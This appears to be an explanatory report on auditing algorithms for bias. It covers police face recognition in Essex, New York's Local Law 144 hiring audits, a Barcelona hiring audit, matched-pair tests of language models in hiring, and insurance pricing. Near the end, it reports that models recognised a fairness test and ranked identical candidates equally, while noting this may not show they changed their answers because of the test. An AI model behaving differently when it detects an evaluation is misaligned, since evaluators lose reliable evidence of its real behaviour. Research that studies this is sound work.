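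This is a much better result than Cognitec's, but a test on which a product makes no errors can't show differences between groups. NPL could find differences only by moving the threshold outside that range. When NPL set the threshold so high that the software missed 5% of people overall, the software missed nearly 10% of Black women. Poor pictures might cause similar misses at a normal threshold, and the test can't rule that out because it used sharp pictures.

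### Two tests of the cameras in Essex

Essex Police began regular use of live face recognition in August 2024. A van-mounted camera compares passers-by with a watchlist of about 2,000 people, and Corsight's software raises an alert when a similarity score reaches 55 out of 100. Thresholds aren't interchangeable between products, which the force seems to have overlooked at first. In an earlier impact assessment, it had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure that NPL had derived for NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

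The force then commissioned two studies of the product it was using. For one, NPL ran Corsight's software on video saved from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. During those deployments, 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras about ten times each, among some 130,000 members of the public. For the other study, the criminologists Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past cameras that Essex Police was using in Chelmsford.

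| | NPL | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 401 | 188 |
| Setting | Recorded video, London and Cardiff, 2022 | Live cameras, Chelmsford, 2025 |
| Recognised at threshold 55 | 89% | 50.7% |
| False alerts | 7, involving 3 people | 6 |
| Recognition by ethnic group | Highest for Black men, but no statistically significant difference | Significantly higher for Black participants |

The same vendor's software had very different recognition rates at the same threshold. The instructions that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) gave its volunteers probably account for some of the gap. According to NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), staff asked them to walk normally through the cameras' view, to avoid bunching together, and not to look down at a phone while approaching. All five test days were bright and sunny. NPL photographed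 the volunteers for the watchlist on the day they walked, whereas a wanted person's custody photograph may be years old. NPL acknowledged that people in a real crowd often hide their faces, by accident or on purpose, but it wanted to measure how the software handled the faces it could process.

The recognition rate varied from 84% to 93% across NPL's five test days, a slightly wider range than between ethnic and gender groups. The Cambridge figure is the better guide to how many wanted people Essex's cameras would recognise, though it comes from one town. NPL's figure is more useful for comparing Corsight with other products, since NEC's software was tested on the same videos.

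#### Why the studies disagreed about bias

The Cambridge and NPL studies both found a difference in recognition rates, in the same direction. NPL measured a rate of 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for White men. Cambridge said chance probably couldn't explain the difference, but NPL found no statistically significant difference by ethnicity, gender or the two combined.

A difference is "not significant" when a test can't rule out chance, so a real difference may still exist. In NPL's test, the system recognised 90.8% of Black volunteers and 87.6% of White ones, a gap of 3.2 points. Given the uncertainty NPL reported, the true gap could be anywhere from one point in favour of White people to about seven in favour of Black people. At a threshold of 40, the rates were 97.4% and 94.2%, the same 3.2-point gap, but the variation between ethnic groups was significant because individual volunteers'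 results were less spread out.

The conditions probably also mattered. When software recognises nearly everyone, as on NPL's sunny videos, recognition rates can't differ much between groups. In NPL's data the gap between Black and White men grew from 4.5 points at a threshold of 40 to 7.8 points at 55, as the software recognised fewer people overall. Cambridge's volunteers were much harder to recognise, so a larger gap there would be unsurprising. More of NPL's Black volunteers also attended on the day with the best recognition rate, which may have created some of the difference NPL found.

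This explanation is likely but not agreed. Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public bodies in the county, recommended that Essex Police bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. The force's own comparison, *Live Facial Recognition*, presents the findings side by side but does not explain the difference.

NPL's definition of fairness also made a favourable verdict easier to reach. It counts software as "equitable" if differences between groups are not statistically significant, or are significant but too small to matter to the people affected. Under the significance rule, software passes more easily when the test is small, because small tests can easily miss a real gap, as with the hiring tools. A safer rule would call software equitable only if the plausible range for the gap excluded gaps of a stated size or larger.

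#### False alerts

Both studies recorded very few false alerts, which makes bias difficult to measure. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, although Black people made up about a quarter of the sample. If false alerts fell on people at random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. Essex Police nevertheless wrote that neither study had found evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people.

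NPL had only seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, from one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man. It lowered the threshold to 50 to get more data. This produced 21 false alerts, and the differences between groups became significant. The FPIR was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White volunteers, with a watchlist of 180,000 faces.

No police watchlist is as long as NPL's list of 180,000, so NPL scaled the results down. When the rate is small, a list one-tenth as long should produce about one-tenth as many false alerts. At a threshold of 55, that means a false alert for 1 in 5,700 passers-by with a list of 18,000, and 1 in 57,000 with a list of 1,800. An FPIR therefore means little without the length of the list. Essex Police tells the public that the likelihood of a false alert is "less than 0.2%" and equates this to fewer than 1 in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is 1 in 500. The percentage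 seems to come from the list of 180,000 and the 1 in 57,000 from the list of 1,800.

Suppose 20,000 people pass a camera that checks faces against a watchlist of 18,000, and ten of the passers-by are on the list. At NPL's rates, the software correctly flags about nine of them and wrongly flags three or four other people, so more than a quarter of its alerts are wrong. If only one person on the list passes, the software still wrongly flags three or four people, and about four-fifths of its alerts are wrong.

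Essex's own records show fewer false alerts than NPL's rate would predict. By February 2026 the force's cameras had scanned 2,586,230 faces over 76 deployments, and Jennings reports 350 correct alerts and four false ones. At NPL's rate of 1 in 57,000, there would have been about 45 false alerts. That rate is very uncertain, since it rests on three people, none of whom was White, while most people in Essex are. The force may also have missed some errors. On several deployments it logged more correct alerts than interventions, so it apparently classed some alerts as correct without an officer stopping the person to check.

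Deployment records can't show what share of people on the watchlist the cameras miss, because nobody knows how many walked past without an alert. The cameras may be missing half of them, and only a test with planted volunteers can reveal this. The Metropolitan Police says the cameras in Croydon reduce crime, but that is a separate question.

#### What Essex Police did with the results

The force received the Cambridge results first and stopped using the cameras, which it last deployed on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objected that police had scanned 2.5 million people while relying on the company's own claims about its software.

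The two studies pointed to different thresholds. The Cambridge study suggested going below 55, which would narrow the gap in who gets recognised. Bland was concerned that, at Essex's settings, the cameras were more likely to catch an offender on the watchlist if they were Black. But in NPL's data, the extra false alerts at lower thresholds fell mainly on Black women. Lowering the threshold could therefore reduce unequal treatment of wanted people while increasing it for innocent passers-by.

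Essex kept its threshold at 55. Paul Taylor, the national policing body's chief scientific adviser, had told the force that lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people and raise the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%. He thought this was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% figure fits NPL's results for a watchlist of 180,000. For a list of 2,000, the increase would be about 90 times smaller. By NPL's own criteria, thresholds of 50 and even 45 would be equitable with a list of 1,800. A threshold of 55 can still be defended, because wanted people are so rare in a crowd that even a tiny rise in the false-alert rate can add more wrong alerts than right ones. But the advice Essex published doesn't make that case with figures for the watchlists the force uses.

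The force has since resumed using the cameras on the streets. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports 22 deployments, 353,000 attempted matches and 173 alerts. Corsight had meanwhile changed its software to reduce the disparity that Cambridge found, so neither study's results necessarily apply to the version now in use. Repeating the Chelmsford walk would show whether the change reduced the disparity.

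## Hiring: auditing who is selected and whether scores predict performance

Unlike a face recognition laboratory, an auditor of hiring software has no right answers against which to check the software's rejections. New York City's Local Law 144 avoids this problem by requiring auditors to measure only how often a tool passes applicants from different groups. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms.

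### What the bias audit calculates

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies to software that scores, classifies or ranks applicants only if the employer considers nothing but the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Such an employer needs an audit less than a year old and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer.

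The auditor needs to know each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and result. The calculation is then simple:

Selection rate = applicants in a group whom the tool passes ÷ all applicants in the group

Scoring rate = applicants in a group who score above the median ÷ all applicants in the group

Impact ratio = a group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

The scoring rate applies to tools that give a score instead of a pass or fail, and the median is the middle score among all applicants. Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In one of the department's worked examples, a résumé screener passes 215 of 412 White men (52.2%) and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%). White men have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black men is their rate divided by the rate for White men, or about 0.81.

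Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In the department's other example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The law lets the employer keep using the tool once it has posted this ratio.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual benchmark of 0.8 comes from guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, has used since 1978. Under this "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not the employer intended it. A low ratio doesn't prove a violation, because the employer can defend the tool by showing that it is job-related. An employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still lose a case.

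*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC itself has called the figure "merely a rule of thumb". The figure could hardly be binding, because the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment lets the EEOC issue binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

In 2026 the federal government moved to drop the guidelines. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unconstitutional because they allow employers to be held liable for unequal effects regardless of intent, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026, Courthouse News). The opinion doesn't bind the courts. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, effective January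 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review. A case on its way to the Supreme Court could also change how far employers are liable for unintended effects.

None of this repeals Local Law 144, which never relied on the 0.8 figure. But the city took its sex and race categories from a federal form, the EEO-1 report, and in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting it. If the EEOC does stop, the city will probably have to write its own list of categories.

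### Pooled data and the middle score

A vendor may give the auditor records from many employers at once. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling is useful because a single employer often has too few applicants to measure a gap, but opposite gaps at different employers cancel out in the combined data.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
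|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Employer B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Pooled | 160 of 400 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 1.0 |

If women do badly at employer A and men do badly at employer B, pooling the results can still produce a perfect ratio, which both employers can post. Pooling can also create a false gap. If one employer passes half of both men and women but attracts mostly men, and another passes a tenth of both but attracts mostly women, the pooled ratio makes the tool look biased against women although neither employer treats them differently.

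An auditor could address both problems by publishing each employer's ratio next to the pooled one. The law doesn't require this, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its published audit contained. The two ratios may differ widely, because employers using the same tool set different thresholds. Pooling also hid low ratios for individual positions in the pymetrics records.

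The scoring rate can miss large differences in who gets interviewed, because it counts who scores above the median, while employers usually interview people near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of their scoring rates is 1. If the employer interviews the top 20 scorers and 18 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is one-ninth of men's. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that the measure couldn't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which later became one of the busiest auditors under the law.

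Auditors also have considerable freedom in choosing data. They can leave out particular periods if they disclose it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). They may use test data where there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected did so. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit tested that function rather than the hiring tool.

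### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

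An employer may have no audit on its website for several reasons, so the figures don't show that few employers use these tools or that most are breaking the law. The employer may not use a covered tool. It may use one and not know about the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept it private, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Or it may have decided that the law doesn't apply, which is the hardest possibility to check because it depends on how the employer uses the score, and only the employer knows that. The law covers an employer that ranks applicants mainly by score, but not one that uses the same software and gives the score and the interview equal weight.

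Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because the 373 employers without an audit could in principle all be complying with the law or all be breaking it. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 replied that the law didn't apply to them. One firm said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers doing the same. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) refers to all 391 as "covered employers", although nobody knows whether the law covers them all.

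*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), based on interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists, helps to explain the low numbers. It found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors who were hired had trouble getting data from vendors, which have no duties under the law. Some guessed applicants' missing race or sex data from their names, which the rules forbid, and one client with no gender data assumed a 50/50 split. Another auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

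Publishing a bad result can also expose an employer to a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the fine of $500 to $1,500 a day for not complying. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Selective publication would explain why only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, when some auditors thought that many or even most tools on the market would fail that benchmark. The auditors' accounts don't prove this explanation, since they were based on experience and not on a sample.

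The larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues seems to contradict this favorable picture. Of its 116 audits, published up to November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference arises because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across a large share of audits. Some low ratios also occur by chance, because the calculation compares every group with the one that had the highest pass rate. If a perfectly fair tool passed half of all applicants, and each of the 14 combinations of sex and race had 50 people, the audit would almost always show at least one ratio below 0.8. Neither count is therefore a good estimate of how many tools discriminate.

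Missing data also makes the ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each group's ratio assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to that group. In that extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, 28% could have been.

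### Enforcement in 2026

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Staff also phoned the city's helpline posing as complainants. The helpline advised one caller to complain to the employer, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

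The 17 are potential violations, not rulings. All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. These companies had at least tried to comply, so the figure can't be generalized to the many employers that had posted nothing.

In its reply, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells the audits the law requires, lists the commitments: tracking complaints properly, checking that employers renew their audits each year, consulting the city's technology office and asking for demonstrations of the tools. The department refused to investigate why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for a complaint, or to follow up fully on the 17 cases. It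 said that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

That last argument is weak because rejected applicants are rarely in a position to complain. For 2026, the city has mostly promised to improve how it handles the few complaints it gets.

### Whether a score predicts performance

Even if the department did all this perfectly and every employer posted an honest ratio of 1, the tools might still be useless. A lottery also passes every group at about the same rate, but it doesn't identify who can do the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the Civil Rights Act applies a different standard to any screening device, namely whether it measures what the job requires. The federal guidelines turned that standard into a framework for validating tests.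 Under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, by contrast, aptitude tests and similar procedures would count as job-related unless a challenger showed otherwise, so employers would have less reason to validate them.

The usual check is criterion validity, the strength of the relationship between applicants' scores and some later measure of their work. That measure, the criterion, could be a supervisor's rating, sales, or whether the person stays for a year. Psychologists normally express the relationship as a correlation, which is 0 if the score predicts nothing and 1 if it predicts perfectly. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who scores one standard deviation above the average applicant will on average perform half a standard deviation better. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely results are spread.)

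The choice of performance criterion matters as much as the validity coefficient. If supervisors underrate women, a program that accurately predicts supervisors' ratings will have high measured validity and will carry the same bias into hiring.

Employers have performance records only for people they hired, which is the selective labels problem again. Here it usually makes a good test look poor. The people hired mostly have high scores, so the evaluator is comparing good scorers with slightly better ones. If the score alone decides who gets in, the correlation among those hired is

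*r*′ = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

where *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the spread of scores among those hired divided by the spread among all applicants. Take a test with a true correlation of 0.5. If the employer hires the top half of scorers, the correlation among its staff is about 0.33, and if it hires the top fifth, about 0.26. Basketball has the same pattern: height matters a great deal for getting into a professional league and much less for ranking the players already in it.

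Evaluators can reverse the formula to recover the original correlation of 0.5 if the score alone decided who was hired, but normally other factors count too. Suppose the employer adds an interview mark, which predicts performance equally well and is unrelated to the test score, and hires the top fifth of applicants on the total. Anyone hired with a low test score must have interviewed very well, so low scorers on the staff perform better than low scorers in general. The test's correlation with performance among staff falls to about 0.18, and the standard correction raises it to only 0.23, less than half the true value.

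A better design is to have all applicants take the test, hide the scores from recruiters, and compare the scores with hires' performance a year later. Recruiters' judgement still affects who is hired, but the scores no longer do so directly. A vendor that reports a validity figure should therefore explain who was in the study, whether recruiters saw the scores, and what correction it applied.

Outsiders can rarely check such figures, because vendors hold the scores and employers hold the performance records. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2020 review by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments varied substantially in their validation practices. There is now a fair amount of evidence about whom AI screening tools pass, but much less from independent researchers about whether the tools' scores predict job performance.

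### An audit of a whole hiring process

Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas audits algorithms, had unusually complete records from Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Employers send the agency their vacancies. An analyst turns each vacancy into search terms, enters them into a commercial platform called TalentClue, picks a shortlist from the results and sends it to the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between September 2017 and September 2022.

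Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell found gaps when splitting the shortlisting step by type of job.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Minimum salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
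| Minimum salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

The gap was negligible for jobs paying less than €15,000. Women were at a disadvantage mainly in full-time or better-paid jobs, and a single ratio for the whole agency would have hidden this, much as the pooled ratio did for employers A and B.

Galdón-Clavell goes too far in concluding that an audit like New York's would have passed the system as non-discriminatory. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, and its ratios describe the step at which a tool selects people, not the final hiring. An auditor's conclusion would also have depended heavily on the year. In 2017, when roughly 18% of candidates were shortlisted, the gap between men and women at that step was about 6.5 percentage points, and even a crude overall ratio would have shown this gap. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points, but the shortlisting rate had also halved, so the gap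 may have narrowed simply because it had become harder for everyone to get shortlisted.

The records also can't show what caused the gaps. They contain nothing on candidates' skills or experience, and 24% don't give the candidate's gender. The agency doesn't keep the analysts' search terms, and neither it nor the auditors could see how TalentClue matches and ranks people. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, were missing from the data. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have deleted their records while cleaning the file.

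Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically collect data on what happens after it hands over a shortlist, so even the reassuring hiring figure is less certain. Validity can't be tested either, because employers know how their hires performed but that information never reaches the analysts who shortlisted them.

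## Testing a system from outside with matched inputs

The Barcelona audit couldn't compare equally qualified men and women, but an outsider with no records can, by inventing the candidates. In a matched-pair test, the tester submits inputs that are identical except for one trait and compares the results. If one invented candidate does better than another with the same skills and experience, the reason can't be a difference in skills or experience.

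Economists first used the method on human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In the later experiment with 83,000 made-up applications, which Bommasani and colleagues used for comparison, the gap was smaller, at 1.6 percentage points within the same employer.

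### The test, step by step

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this kind of experiment on 14 large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked each model whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

1. Choose the trait and a signal for it. Gao and colleagues tested race, and signalled it with names from published lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names.
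2. Build the pairs. For each of 6,006 real US job advertisements, they made four pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, or 24,024 pairs in all.
3. Submit the applications under the same conditions and in random order. The order matters most on a website where prices may change during the test. Gao and colleagues sent each application as a separate request with identical instructions, so no model saw both members of a pair together.
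4. Compare the answers within each pair. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443.
5. Compute the gap and its interval. With *b* and *c* for the two counts of split decisions and *n* for the number of pairs:

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*] ÷ *n*

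For GPT-3.5, the gap is 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names (510 ÷ 24,024), with an interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Two unmatched groups of the same size would have produced an interval about two-thirds wider, because differences between the applicants would have added noise.

GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of all applicants, so its impact ratio is about 0.98, far above the usual benchmark of 0.8. The gap looks larger in the rejection rates, which were about 10% for Black-named applicants and 8% for White-named ones.

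### Conflicting results on language models

GPT-3.5 was the only model in the experiment that favoured White names. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 was the only older model in the experiment.

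*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, explicitly stating each candidate's race, gender and disability. After post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and social norms, the models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. The researchers also tested ten of the models as they were before post-training and found much smaller effects. This is partly because the earlier versions largely ignored qualifications too. Post-training increased the weight the models gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%.

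Salary estimates favored men instead. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, in two recruiter roles, to estimate a salary. The male versions got estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher in all ten combinations of model and role. GPT-4o-mini advanced women slightly more often than men in Gao's study, but in this one, acting as a recruiter, it estimated $899 more for the male version. An audit of only one of these steps would have missed the difference in the other.

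Keita and colleagues' pairs differed in wording as well as gender, however. For example, the male résumés described a "technical" professional and the female ones an "understanding" one. Part of the pay gap is a response to such adjectives. In a smaller test with the same wording for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior expert role.

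Leaving names off résumés doesn't prevent bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names but included languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies typical of particular groups. Those with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally ranked above those with Malay or Indian ones. Some markers, such as a robotics club, might be relevant to a job, but in a separate check where only the language differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested. A model that favours Black names in an American test may therefore still disadvantage minorities elsewhere.

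The most recent models may have smaller gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They planned 36 comparisons between groups and found no statistically significant gaps after correcting for the number of comparisons. Their instructions were very short, though, which can affect the results.

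### How the set-up changes the answer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts still warned against discrimination.

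Asking a model to explain its decisions also changes them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models became up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate when they had to give reasons. In the Singapore study, requiring reasons slightly widened the average gap between groups, though the effect varied by model. Karvonen and Marks found that models justified biased decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so the reasons are poor evidence of fairness.

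Results also depend on how many candidates the model sees in each request. When Tan and colleagues had models score résumés one at a time, those with male markers ranked above those with female markers in all four ethnic groups. When models chose between each marked résumé and a neutral one, Indian and Malay women ranked above the men. When candidates are compared side by side, their position in the list also affects the result. In Vohra and Ravikiran's lists of four, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. With 15 candidates, *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) found severe position bias in a small model, which did well when the right résumé came first. Testers have to rotate the order because a position effect can otherwise look like discrimination.

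Names are an imperfect signal of race because they also suggest education, income and citizenship. If a model rates Emily above Lakisha, the difference may reflect class. Using many names prevents one unusual name from deciding the result, but it doesn't separate race from class if most of the names in a group have the same associations. The names also have to be tested on the same applications. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's data, Black and White names appeared on different résumés, and rewording the instructions appeared to disadvantage Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers compared similar résumés.

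### Car insurance quotes

A comparison website will quote a price to anyone who fills in its form, so outsiders can test insurers' pricing without the insurers' help. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, submitted 7,680 queries to a popular Italian site in January 2024, in random order. They also submitted some queries twice, to see how much prices varied when the inputs stayed the same. In 98% of these control pairs, the cheapest quotes were within €5 of each other.

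The cheapest quotes for drivers born in Morocco always differed by more than €5 from those for otherwise identical drivers born in Milan. The median difference was €125 in favour of drivers born in Milan, compared with €103 for drivers born in China. Some Moroccan-born drivers got cheaper quotes, so the penalty wasn't uniform. The median difference between men and women was zero and the average was €4. Control pairs differed by €7 on average, so the test provides no evidence that gender affected the cheapest price.

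A similar test in Britain led to a dispute about what the price differences mean. *Discriminatory pricing*, a 2022 report by the consumer charity Citizens Advice, estimated that people of colour might be paying £250 a year more for car insurance than White people. The figure came from about 18,000 people who had sought debt advice. The charity also collected 649 quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes. Insurance Business reported that these quotes showed no statistically significant difference between customers, but average prices were higher in areas with large communities of colour.

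The Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity, and that two people in the same postcode pay the same premium if all other rating factors match, according to Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'*. That agrees with the charity's own test. The disagreement is about postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity but can also reflect theft, traffic and accidents. Zafar's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* reports that BBC Verify later collected thousands of quotes for identical drivers at different addresses and found prices a third higher in some of the areas with the biggest minority populations. These quotes couldn't settle the disagreement because they contain no information about claims.

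The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, could obtain that information. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, analysed 6.1 million policies. In Luton, one of the places with the largest remaining gaps, the difference shrank from almost £300 to £28 after the researchers accounted for expected claims and other factors such as age. Most of the "penalty" therefore followed what insurers expected to pay out. The expected claims came from the insurers' own models, which could themselves be biased. The researchers checked them against actual claims, but data on actual claims were missing more often. They also didn't know each driver's ethnicity, so they used the ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood. They couldn't say what caused the remaining £28 because they didn't have the insurers' full algorithms.

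### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing one trait changes the answer | Whether the difference matches real risk or ability, and how many real people it affects |
| Outcome data | How real decisions differ between groups, and how much of the gap matches later claims or job performance | What inside the system produces the rest of the gap |
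| The model itself | Which inputs or training stages produce a gap, and whether changing the model removes it | What staff do with the output |

The results of a query test apply only to the system that received the queries. The résumé experiments tested bare models, but hiring products add their own instructions, filters and data, so the experiments do not show how a particular vendor's product treats applicants. Outsiders can test a finished product if it is open to the public. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) sent questions in several English dialects to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and got worse answers when the questions were in the dialects of minority groups. Hiring software is harder to test from outside, because usually only the employer can submit a job and see the scores.

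A vendor can forbid automated queries in its terms of use or block them. The Italian website blocked the researchers' queries even though they kept changing their internet addresses, so they had to enter some queries by hand and drop some of the values they had planned to test.

The model may also detect the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical résumés under different names and asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models ranked all four candidates equally every time. They did the same when the résumés differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models adjusted their answers because they detected a test. The ties still make such a test uninformative. Varying the quality of the résumés disguised the test well, and only 2% of answers mentioned fairness.

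Access to the model lets a tester look for the cause of a gap. Karvonen and Marks recorded a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it processed texts about people of different races. The difference between the averages gave them a "direction" that corresponded to race. They then adjusted the activity for each new résumé to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case. The adjustment also reduced bias when a historically Black college was the only clue to race, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the college's prestige. A tester who could only query the models would have had great difficulty separating these two explanations.

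### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If a US employer shows that a tool with unequal effects is job-related, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer equally well. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that proving this seems to require building a rival model, which few claimants can afford, while vendors protect their data and models as trade secrets.

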